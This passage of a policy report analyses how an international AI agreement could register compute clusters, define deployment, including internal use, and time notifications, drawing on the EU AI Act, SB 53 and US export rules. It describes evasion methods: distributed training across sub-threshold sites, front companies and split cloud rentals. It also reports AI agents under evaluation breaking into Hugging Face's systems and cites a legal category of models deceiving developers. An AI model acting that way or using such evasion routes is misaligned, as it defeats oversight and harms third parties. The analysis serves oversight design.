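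That assumption is now doubtful. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their changes only occasionally, over ordinary internet connections. Many sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each could therefore train a single large model together.

The draft already prohibited this. Its phrase "networked to perform workloads together" covered sites that train one model, whatever the speed of the connection, and another article forbade owners to break up a cluster to avoid registration. But a violation would be hard to prove. A site with 16 H100s was lawful by itself, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny any connection with the others. In the SALT I dispute, the parties disagreed about what "heavy" meant. The draft's wording is clear enough, but inspectors may not know about the other sites that make the one they found unlawful.

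Rahman, who works at MIRI, published the full study in May 2026. It uses a computer model of distributed training to estimate what a developer could achieve in up to two years with sites small enough to escape registration. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. At 10^25 FLOP, distributed training costs roughly three times as much as training in one place. A company with no reason to avoid registration would gain little from spending the extra money, but it could be worth paying for a company that the law would otherwise stop from training.

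Experiments support the lower end of these estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 2025 research in which startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Covenant-72B, which participants trained over the internet, has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8×10^23 FLOP to train. Rahman reports that it matched Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model of similar size. A run this large would need approval under the MIRI draft, so training over the internet already works at a scale that the drafters wanted to supervise.

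The estimates for larger runs are less certain. Rahman fitted the most important parts of the computer model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the AI model, then extrapolated by a factor of up to 300 in size and 250 in the number of copies. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough training data. Even if the estimates are right, distributed training produces a worse model for the same compute. In Rahman's calculation, a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to an efficient single-cluster run of about 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

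So there is good evidence of a gap near the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, but the claim that someone could secretly exceed California's threshold of 10^26 rests mostly on extrapolation. Hyperdimensional's essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that a threshold for each facility would encourage developers to split training runs between sites, but doubted that training would work across different kinds of chip. Rahman cites later research that combined several kinds in one run without making the model worse, which weakens that objection somewhat.

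### The memory limit

To fix this, MIRI added memory to the definition. A cluster would be covered if either its speed or its memory exceeded that of 16 H100s. Together, 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to an AI chip.

Memory matters because the chips at a site have to hold the model while they train it. If the model does not fit, developers must split one copy across several sites, which then exchange much more data over slow connections. They could train a smaller model instead, but adding more compute to a small model brings diminishing returns. Rahman estimates that the new limit would reduce the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. The main model in the running example has 200 billion, so it would fit under the old definition but not the new one.

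Older chips tend to have a lot of memory for their speed. One version of Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, has the same 80 GB of memory as the H100 but less than a third of the speed. Fifty of these A100s are just below the original limit, although together they have 4,000 GB of memory.

| Chip | Memory of each chip | Most chips allowed by speed alone | Most chips allowed by speed and memory |
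|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| GH200 | 144 GB | 16 | 8 |
| Chip in the GB200 NVL72 | 192 GB | 7 | 6 |

The memory limit also halves the allowance for the GH200, which is newer than the A100. It changes little for the fastest chips, because their speed already keeps their allowance low.

MIRI claimed in April that the change would nearly double the cost of secret distributed training and require five times as many sites. Rahman's full report gives the same figure for sites but puts the cost increase at roughly 50 per cent for a 10^25 FLOP model. The table explains some of the extra sites, since 50 A100s that once fitted at one site would now need at least four. The rest presumably make up for the lower efficiency of smaller sites.

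A 50 per cent increase would raise the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from about $31 million to $46 million, which would not deter a government. The number of sites matters more, because each one needs equipment and staff, and any of them could lead investigators to the rest. Rahman accepts that the limit makes evasion harder but not impossible, and recommends it together with chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections.

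The change places little burden on honest owners, because workstations, servers with eight 80 GB chips and most film-rendering computers would stay below 1,280 GB. The companion text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still lacked the memory limit in June 2026, so the two versions of the draft would cover different clusters.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be sufficient. If it were not, the parties could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but tracking clusters would become harder and more intrusive. Halving the size limit to eight H100-equivalents, for instance, would bring it close to the size of a standard server.

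A simpler fix would be to count chips by owner as well as by site. A company with 16 H100s in each of ten offices would then have to register all 160, even if it said the offices worked separately. Someone determined to hide a network could still divide the chips among front companies, but would have to lie about who owned them instead of staying silent. Whoever organises a run should also have to report it, whatever the size of each site. With both rules in place, a state that failed to report the run would break the agreement even if each site looked lawful to an inspector.

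A notification agreement would not have to cover all computing to be useful. It would help if it covered the large commercial clusters where developers now do most of their training and made anything outside them slower, more expensive and harder to explain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he calls unrealistic at best. That is a serious objection to a permanent ban, which would have to stop every secret project.

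### Four companies and four countries

In the running example, the subsidiary does its reinforcement learning in a leased data centre abroad. The developer, the subsidiary, the owner of the chips and the data centre could all be in different countries. An American export rule of January 2025 recognised that separate companies might own a data centre, guard the building, own the computers, secure their systems and use the compute, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

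The MIRI draft requires each party to report its own runs and those of "any entity within its jurisdiction", and to register the clusters within its jurisdiction. It does not define "jurisdiction". States usually claim authority over what happens on their territory and over their own companies abroad, so several parties might be responsible for the same run, and each could assume that another would report it.

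The state that hosts a data centre is well placed to report its hardware because it can demand import records, measure power use and send inspectors. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But the host government may not know what a foreign tenant is training, and a developer can choose a host that has not joined the agreement.

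A duty can instead be based on nationality, applying to every company registered or headquartered in a party's territory, wherever the company operates. This covers a developer that rents chips abroad in its own name. But a subsidiary it sets up under another country's law has a different nationality, so the duty may not apply to it.

The third approach, control, focuses on the parent company behind the subsidiary. The parent's government is most likely to learn about the whole project, since the parent knows how the separate runs fit together. But that government usually has no right to inspect the foreign site and must rely on the company's records.

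### The American rule on rented chips

American export controls show how a country can move from one of these approaches to another as companies adapt. Before November 2026, companies needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. They also needed one to supply any company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or certain other countries. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the second requirement applied to such companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

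Both requirements concerned the delivery of chips, but a customer can use a chip without taking delivery. The Commerce Department had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could apparently rent them in a data centre in South-East Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. The chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, published in January 2025, that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

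The department's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides restricted companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, or 47 times the MIRI limit.

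Three parts of the rule would be useful in an AI agreement. First, the threshold depends on how much compute restricted customers receive, regardless of the data centre's total size. Second, the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers". According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these can be separate sites with a digital connection, if they pool their computers, spread work among themselves or keep copies of the same data "as a unified whole". Third, the rule covers access through an intermediary, such as when an unrestricted company trains a model for a restricted one.

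The rule also applies after the chips are installed. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the duty falls on anyone who holds the hardware, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing it. If the operator starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold, the department treats that change of use as a transfer that needs permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already working abroad can come under the rule this way. A register that recorded only purchases and removals would miss this change.

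The rule's phrase "as a unified whole" is vague, and a lawyer could argue that it excludes sites that train separate copies of a model and combine them only occasionally. The MIRI draft's "networked to perform workloads together" covers such sites more clearly. The American threshold also depends on what suppliers and operators know about their customers. If a developer rents 600 H100s from each of three unrelated cloud companies, each company sees a customer below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this practice to splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports. Only the developer knows the total, so a notification duty cannot fall on cloud companies alone.

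Even the rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the department had supported a bill, which did not become law, to give it authority over remote access. The department maintains that the 2023 rule already prohibited some of this renting, because it covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review points out that the earlier rule did not expressly apply those words to computing services. For three years, companies built data centres and signed contracts based on a reading of the rule that the department now rejects. An AI agreement should state whether its definition of a user includes those who rent chips.

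The American rule is a unilateral licensing requirement for companies, and it does not oblige any government to notify another. It does show that a state can write a duty that follows the user's parent company across borders, though operators abroad may not comply.

### The leased site in the running example

Suppose the subsidiary wants to complete its run of 4×10^24 FLOP in 30 days. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed, it needs about 3,900 H100s. A site of that size is more than 240 times the MIRI draft's registration threshold, but it has less than 4 per cent of the capacity at which the hardware test in the Commerce proposal of 2024 would have required a report.

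Which state would give notice, and how much it could say, depends on the basis of the duty.

| Basis of the duty | State that gives notice | What it can most easily learn |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The host of the data centre | The number of chips, their power use and the tenant's name |
| Nationality of the chip owner | The cloud company's state | The chip-hours that the subsidiary paid for |
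| Nationality of the user | The subsidiary's state | The size and type of the subsidiary's run |
| Control | The developer's state | Both runs that produced the main model |

Only the developer's state is likely to see that the two runs total 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the hypothetical agreement's threshold. The host sees at most a run of 4×10^24 FLOP. But if the agreement relied on control alone and the developer disclosed nothing, no other state would have a duty to report the 3,900 chips.

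The parties should therefore require two notices. The host state would report the cluster and the company that uses it, including the ultimate parent. The developer's state would report the run and its cumulative compute. Each would have to report even if the other already had. Similarly, an American rule of January 2026, printed in the Federal Register, requires companies that seek a licence to export chips to list both remote users located in China or certain other countries and users elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

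Space law shows the risk of relying on one notice when several states are involved. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, a state counts as a "launching State" if it launches a satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. If several states qualify, they must agree which one will register the satellite. Some commercial satellites have gone unregistered because no state accepted the task. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this risk for its most strictly controlled chemicals by requiring both the sending and the receiving party to notify its secretariat before a transfer. The MIRI draft likewise involves both parties when chips cross a border.

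Two notices covering the same run can lead to double counting. If another government added the host's report of 4×10^24 FLOP to the developer's total of 1.2×10^25, it would count the subsidiary's run twice and get 1.6×10^25. A shared reference number for each run would prevent this. Honest states may also report different figures because they count differently, as often happens with exports and imports of less strictly controlled chemicals. The agreement would need a single method for counting chips and a single rule for when a lease begins.

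These problems are manageable because a mismatch between the two states' reports gives other governments something specific to ask about. If the host registers 3,900 chips leased to a foreign subsidiary and the parent's state reports no training, other governments can ask what the chips are being used for. They may never learn that the site exists if neither state has to report.

Companies will object that two governments receive their information instead of one. To address this, the host's notice can leave out details of the model and its training data, which the host does not need to know. Making both states responsible would be harder to defend for a ban or a licence, because one state could approve a run that the other had forbidden. For those duties, the agreement would have to specify which state's decision prevails.

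Two notices also give some protection when one of the states has not joined the agreement. If the host has not joined, the developer's state still has to report the run, and if the developer's state has not joined, the host still has to report the cluster. If neither has joined, nobody has a duty to report. The MIRI draft tries to prevent that case by denying AI chips to states that do not join, which would require every country that makes or resells the chips to cooperate.

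## Which uses of a model count as deployment

A chip register can show that a company could run a large model, but not whether anyone has used one. In the running example, the developer's staff use the main model for research for months before any customer gets access to it. Whether a duty to give notice of deployment covers those months depends on which event the agreement treats as deployment, and existing laws define deployment by different events.

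### Six events to choose from

The earliest use that could count as deployment is first internal use, which can be hard to date because staff often start using a model before it is finished. According to an Anthropic account quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), the company gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". A developer may then run the model as agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, and let them act on the internet or on other companies' systems. Later it may give access to a few partners, open a service to the public or publish the model's parameters (its weights). After release, it may change the model so much that customers are in effect using a new one.

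Publishing the weights is the only one of these steps that a developer can't reverse. The developer can close a public service or withdraw an agent's permissions, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Notice after publication therefore comes too late for other governments to ask for a delay. Notice of internal use could come months earlier.

### "Placing on the market" and "putting into service"

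The EU AI Act has two terms for first supplying an AI product. In *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, "placing on the market" means "the first making available" of a system or model on the Union market, which is supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, either to whoever will deploy it or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

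"Own use" seems to cover internal deployment, but the second term applies only to systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A system is a model with an interface and other components. The Act applies to the developer of a general-purpose model only when the developer places it on the market, and a company that runs a bare model internally could argue that it has not placed the model on the market.

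The Act's preamble narrows this gap. Under *Recital 97*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if the company that made it builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for covering internal models, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful research, and adding them makes it part of a system.

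The same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but it also excludes models used before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities". A developer using a model to design its next model would probably rely on the research exclusion. Its case would be weaker if staff also used the model to write code for the company's products, since research would no longer be the sole purpose.

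Pistillo treats the coverage of internal deployment as an open question. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reads "putting into service" as referring to internal deployment, and Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the Act would cover most internal models in working use. The agreement between these two papers carries less weight because Pistillo co-wrote the first and the second cites his analysis for its main steps. The European Commission takes a middle position in its non-binding guidance. It counts a model's use in an internal process as placing on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for third parties, or affects the rights of people in the Union.

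The Act's duty to notify the Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP is triggered by compute, but it also depends on these definitions. The duty falls on a "provider", and a company becomes one only by placing a model on the market or putting a system into service. A company that never released its largest model could claim that it was not a provider. A treaty can avoid this problem by placing the duty on whoever trains or uses the model.

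### California, Washington and China

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a frontier model "available to a third party" to run, copy, change or build into other software. Internal use is therefore not deployment. The law also excludes access given to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". It has no test for which purpose is primary, so a developer could describe its first customers as evaluators. It also doesn't define "third party", so it is unclear whether a subsidiary is one.

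Under a separate duty, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. "Large" means that the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so a well-funded start-up with few sales would not have to send these summaries.

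Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they review risks when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff use the model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on the results.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, has nearly the same provisions on internal use, but it also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Kwon and Casper note that registration would identify the developers but not the systems they run internally.

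The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025, defines deployment as release or access "outside the custody of the developer". The bill would require all covered developers to hand over code, data and weights on request, but its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which would have little effect on a company that uses its model only internally. Officials also can't request documents about a model they don't know exists.

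China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide services "to the public" in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use it without offering such a service. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and an entry in the government's register of algorithms. A Chinese developer could use a model internally for years, or sell it only abroad, without any duty under these measures.

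| Event | EU AI Act | SB 53 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | Probably "putting into service", unless the sole purpose is research | Not deployment; risk summaries only | Outside the rules |
| Internal agents with outside access | As for internal use | As for internal use | Outside the rules |
| Access for a few partners | "Placing on the market" if commercial | Deployment, unless mainly for development or evaluation | Outside the rules unless the public is served |
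| Public service | "Placing on the market" | Deployment | Covered |
| Publication of weights | "Placing on the market" | Deployment | Unclear; the duties fall on whoever provides a service |
| Major change after release | Usually the same model, with continuing duties | New public report if the change is substantial | Updated register entry if the filed details change |

All three sets of rules are clearest about public services. These are the uses that other governments need the least help discovering, because their officials can open an account.

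### The internal deployment gap

A developer's staff may use a more powerful system than any customer does. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often run internal versions without the training that makes a public model refuse harmful requests. Staff can also give these versions permission to change the company's code or start training runs, and no customer or outside researcher sees the results.

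A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He also cites a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, which found that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

The amount of research that these models do has grown in 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to its software in May. In September the company estimated that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

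OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work. The results also depend on what a company counts. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code, which is more than the company reported for May 2026. At OpenAI, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Even a much lower estimate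 would mean that companies are using unreleased models to help build their successors, though the figures don't show that research has become automatic.

If the parties want to know how fast a rival's research is moving, they need notice of internal use as well as training. A government might reply that it already learns from a notice of training that a model exists, but it can't learn from that notice whether the developer has ten people trying the model or thousands of agents using it to improve the next one.

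### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating before any release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Drafters can test their definitions against this incident.

| Event that triggers notice | Would notice have been due before the break-in? |
|---|---|
| Service to the public | No |
| Access for a third party | No, because OpenAI had not given Hugging Face the model to use |
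| Own use, as in the EU | Probably not, because the Act excludes testing before a system enters service |
| First internal use, including evaluation | Yes |
| More than 1,000 agents at once | Yes, if the roughly 1,200 agents that METR counted ran together |
| Outside access granted by the developer | No, because OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated |
| Effect on an outside system | No, only afterwards |

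SB 53's rules on incidents might not have required a report either. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Nothing published about the break-in suggests harm on that scale.

The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The evaluation tested hacking rather than deception, so that exception might not apply. But someone would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

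The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. According to Kwon and Casper, signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release the model. This duty would apply only to models within the scope of the Act.

A trigger based on outside access has to account for unintended access. An agreement could require one notice when a developer permits agents to act on systems outside its control, and another when it learns that they have done so without permission. The second notice would report an incident, so it would suit a channel like the one the United States and China have discussed. It would also depend on the developer discovering the access. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried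 it out.

Notice of the evaluation itself would not have protected Hugging Face, but another government would have learned that OpenAI was testing a large model's hacking skills and might have asked how the company kept the agents contained. That benefit is modest, and the public-service and third-party definitions would not have provided it, because they would not have required notice of the evaluation.

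### Captive use in chemical plants

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar question about chemicals that never leave a factory. Some processes create a listed chemical in one step and use it up in the next, which chemists call "captive use". Since the plant never bottles or sells the chemical, its owner could claim to have produced nothing that needed declaring, and states disagreed about whether such chemicals counted.

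On 30 November 2004, the states agreed on what counts as production of chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, the less strictly controlled lists. Under the OPCW's *Understanding of the Concept of “Captive Use” in Connection with Declarations* (2004), production includes intermediates, by-products and waste "produced and consumed within a defined chemical manufacturing sequence". This applies to chemicals that are stable enough for the plant to separate but that it does not separate in normal operation. States had to apply the rule by 1 January 2005 for Schedule 2 and 1 January 2006 for Schedule 3.

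On 10 November 2005 the states adopted the same wording for Schedule 1. The OPCW's *Understanding Relating to the Concept of “Captive Use” in Connection with Declarations* (2005) records that the convention's scientific advisers knew of no current examples, but that the states wanted a rule in place before any appeared. The negotiators had included a document on captive use of Schedule 1 chemicals in the papers they passed on in 1992, so the question took 13 years to settle.

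The stability condition would translate well to AI. A model changes constantly during training, and nobody could usefully report every version. Once a developer has saved a version that staff can work with, the developer could also release it, whether or not it plans to. An agreement could treat that version as a finished model for notification purposes.

The comparison has limits. According to the decision on Schedule 1, consumption "of itself, is not a declarable activity", so the decision covers making the chemical but not using it. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that an unreleased model still counts as a model. Such a rule would prevent a developer from using the lack of a product to conceal a training run, but it would not show how much the developer uses the resulting model.

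The Schedule 1 decision also shows how a definition written for declarations can affect a limit. The convention caps how much of the Schedule 1 chemicals a state may make for permitted purposes, and the states recognised that counting captive production towards the caps might hinder legitimate work. They asked the Executive Council to deal promptly with any request to change a limit for that reason. An AI agreement that used one definition of deployment for both notices and a ban would have the same problem, so the two duties should have separate definitions.

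### Why a deployment trigger needs a measure of scale

Chemical declarations stay manageable because they are required only above set quantities. For Schedule 2, a plant site must declare if it handles more than 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne in a year, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3, the threshold is 30 tonnes produced in a year. Internal deployment has no agreed unit for setting a threshold. Without a threshold, an engineer who tries a model for an afternoon would count the same as a research department run largely by agents.

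Training compute cannot supply the unit, because it stays the same however much a developer uses the model. More inference can make a fixed model achieve more, just as extra attempts raise its score in an evaluation. A model that finds a correct proof on 2 per cent of independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one in 100:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Making extra attempts at a problem works well only if something, such as a program that checks proofs, can recognise the correct answer. A developer can also improve a model's results without further training by dividing a large project among many copies of it.

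The amounts of compute can be very large. Pistillo quotes a 2025 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the goal of an AI research intern running on "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (AI chips). At 20 per cent of their top speed, 200,000 H100s would perform 1.2×10^25 FLOP, the entire training compute of the main model in the running example, in about three and a half days. If that goal were met, a state that reported only training would leave out all of the intern's work.

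Kwon and Casper report that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must update their risk reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through "access to additional tools" or an "increase in inference compute". The code sets no numerical threshold, and the developer decides what is material. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report. An agreement should therefore measure the cumulative change since the last notice.

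### Three measures compared

Kwon and Casper suggest cumulative inference compute as a possible trigger for regulation. They expect it to be harder to manipulate than a test based on what a system does, but warn that it may not track risk. Its main weakness is that it also rises with a model's popularity. A chatbot based on the model in the running example, with 100 million daily users who each exchange 2,000 tokens with it, would use about 8×10^22 FLOP a day. In about ten days, it would use more compute than 2,000 research agents would use in four months if each processed 100 tokens a second around the clock. The measure works better if it counts only inference that the developer runs for its own purposes.

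The number of agents running at once is easier to understand, and it gives some idea of how much work a company could give them. But the number depends on how the company divides the work. One agent can start ten others for a minute each, and a developer can give one fast agent the work of several slow ones, so two companies could do the same research and report very different numbers.

The degree of an agent's outside access is the measure closest to the danger that the Hugging Face incident revealed. An agreement could distinguish agents that have no outside connection, agents that can only read from the internet, and agents that can run programs or spend money on systems belonging to others. A few agents in the last group may matter more than thousands in the first. But this measure would miss research by isolated agents, and it relies on the developer knowing what its agents can reach.

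| Measure | What it shows best | What it misses | Easiest way to distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute for the developer's own use | Volume of internal work | Small but dangerous uses | Use a smaller derived model |
| Agents at once | Capacity to delegate work | How much each agent does | Redefine an agent |
| Outside access | Possible harm to others | Research behind closed doors | Describe access as narrower than it is |

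Kwon and Casper also consider tests based on how a system is used, such as whether a company relies on its work or runs it with reduced safeguards. These are closer to what governments want to know, but an outsider can't easily check the answers. For notices between rival states, it is safer to use a number that a cloud bill or chip log could support, with outside access as a second trigger because even a few agents can do harm.

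The rules on inference compute also have to be consistent with the rules on training. When a research agent produces text that the developer later uses as training data, the same compute could count as internal use, as synthetic data generation or as part of reinforcement learning. A developer near the threshold for one category would prefer to record the compute under another. The simplest solution is to count it under every category that applies and identify the overlap in the notice.

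### The objection that notices would flood the recipient

A broader definition of deployment produces more notices. If ten developers each gave staff a new snapshot of a model every week, and every first use required a notice, the recipient would get 520 a year, before counting evaluations. Officials might miss the few that mattered, and a government could deliberately hide something among routine reports. Kwon and Casper raise a related concern, that broad rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

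This objection is good against a duty to report every use, but weaker against a duty with thresholds. The parties could require one notice for each model, treat its snapshots as versions of the same model, and ask for an update only when the compute used for internal inference passes the next power of ten. With thresholds at 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a model would need at most four notices for its internal use. Further notices would cover the first outside access, public release and publication of weights. Evaluation would need no separate notice unless it passed one of the same thresholds.

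The lowest step would have to be well below a typical training threshold. If the parties reused the 10^25 FLOP threshold from their training rule, they would be notified of little besides very large internal projects.

### The months of research use in the running example

The main model has 200 billion parameters, so each token takes about 4×10^11 FLOP to process. Suppose that the staff run 2,000 agents for 120 days, at the rate of 100 tokens a second used above:

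2,000 × 100 × 86,400 × 120 × (4×10^11) ≈ 8.3×10^23 FLOP

That is about 7 per cent of the compute that trained the model. It would take around 400 H100s running at 20 per cent of their top speed, which is enough chips to appear in a register under the MIRI draft.

| Test | Result for the 120 days |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed, even if the use is in the Union, because the purpose is research |
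| SB 53 | Nothing due, because the model is below 10^26 operations |
| China's Interim Measures | Nothing due, because there is no public service |
| Internal inference above 10^23 FLOP | Notice on day 15 |
| Internal inference above 10^25 FLOP | No notice |
| More than 1,000 agents at once | Notice on day 1 |
| Outside access | Notice only if the agents can act on outside systems |

The developer could still avoid the 10^23 FLOP threshold by giving its staff the distilled model instead. If that model had 20 billion parameters, processing the same number of tokens would take only 8.3×10^22 FLOP. The distilled model might do the research nearly as well, since it learned from the main model. The parties could add together the internal use of a model and of everything derived from it. This would help if a developer divided the work so that neither model reached the threshold alone, but not if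 the staff used only the smaller model, because the total would still be below the threshold. To cover that case, the agreement would need the count of agents or a lower first step.

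## When notice is due and what it must contain

An agreement that covers a training run or an internal use must also set a deadline for notifying the other parties. Notice could be due when the developer plans the run, just before the run starts, when the developer can foresee that total compute will pass a threshold, or when it does pass. The agreement could also require notice after a material change or at fixed intervals.

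Early notice gives other governments time to ask questions while the developer can still change its plans, but it is less reliable because developers cancel or resize training runs. Notice given when a run crosses a threshold is accurate but may arrive after most of the computation is done.

### Three existing rules

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify after its model meets the compute condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission reasons that developers allocate compute before they start training, so they should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run. The provider must notify if the estimate reaches the threshold, and otherwise must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists.

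The Commerce proposal in the Federal Register set four reporting dates a year: 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. On each date, a company would have reported any covered run or cluster it planned for the following six months. After a report, a company with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm this on each of the next seven dates, and could then stop.

In the version of the MIRI draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, the treaty's agency has 30 days to respond to a report of a planned run, and its silence counts as approval. The agency can extend the period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time, though a party may appeal against excessive delay. The version by Scher and colleagues instead requires inspectors from the United States and China to be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse.

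The silence rule protects developers from an agency that never answers, but the unlimited extensions take away most of that protection. American merger law is better balanced. It also starts with a 30-day waiting period for most deals, which the authorities can extend by demanding documents, but the extension normally ends 30 days after the companies supply them. The paper's version of the draft is harder to defend, because each of two rivals could stop the other's training by withholding a signature.

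If an agreement requires only notification, nobody has to approve a run, so the recipient's silence needs no legal effect. The 30 days would only be time for questions.

### The dates in the running example

Suppose the developer pre-trains the main model from 1 to 23 March 2027, and the subsidiary plans 30 days of reinforcement learning from 1 April. The cumulative total would pass 10^25 FLOP on 15 April, halfway through the subsidiary's run. The table applies the timing of each rule to the hypothetical agreement's threshold. In the first case, the developer approves both runs on 10 January. In the second, it does not decide on the reinforcement learning until 20 March.

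| Rule | Both runs approved on 10 January | Second run approved on 20 March |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, online version | Report by 30 January to start on 1 March | Report on 20 March, start no earlier than 19 April if the agency stays silent |
| EU AI Act | Notice by 24 January | Notice by 3 April, two days after the planned start |
| Commerce proposal | Notice on 15 January | Notice on 15 April, the day the total passes the threshold |

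The Commerce proposal produces the earliest notice in the first case only because of when the developer approved its plan. If the developer had approved the plan on 16 January, notice would not have been due until 89 days later, after pre-training had finished. Only the MIRI rule always requires notice before the run, which delays the run by 18 days in the second case.

A treaty also adds a step, because the company must inform its government before the government can inform anyone else. If each had two weeks, other parties could hear of a 23-day run after it had ended. The government's deadline should therefore start when the company knew of the run. If it started when the government found out, a government that never asked its companies would never miss the deadline.

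### Iran and Code 3.1

The IAEA and Iran have argued since 2007 over whether notice of a nuclear plant is due when a state decides to build it or only when it is nearly ready. Iran's safeguards agreement, under which the agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, requires Iran to provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility". Code 3.1 of a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, sets the deadline for meeting that requirement.

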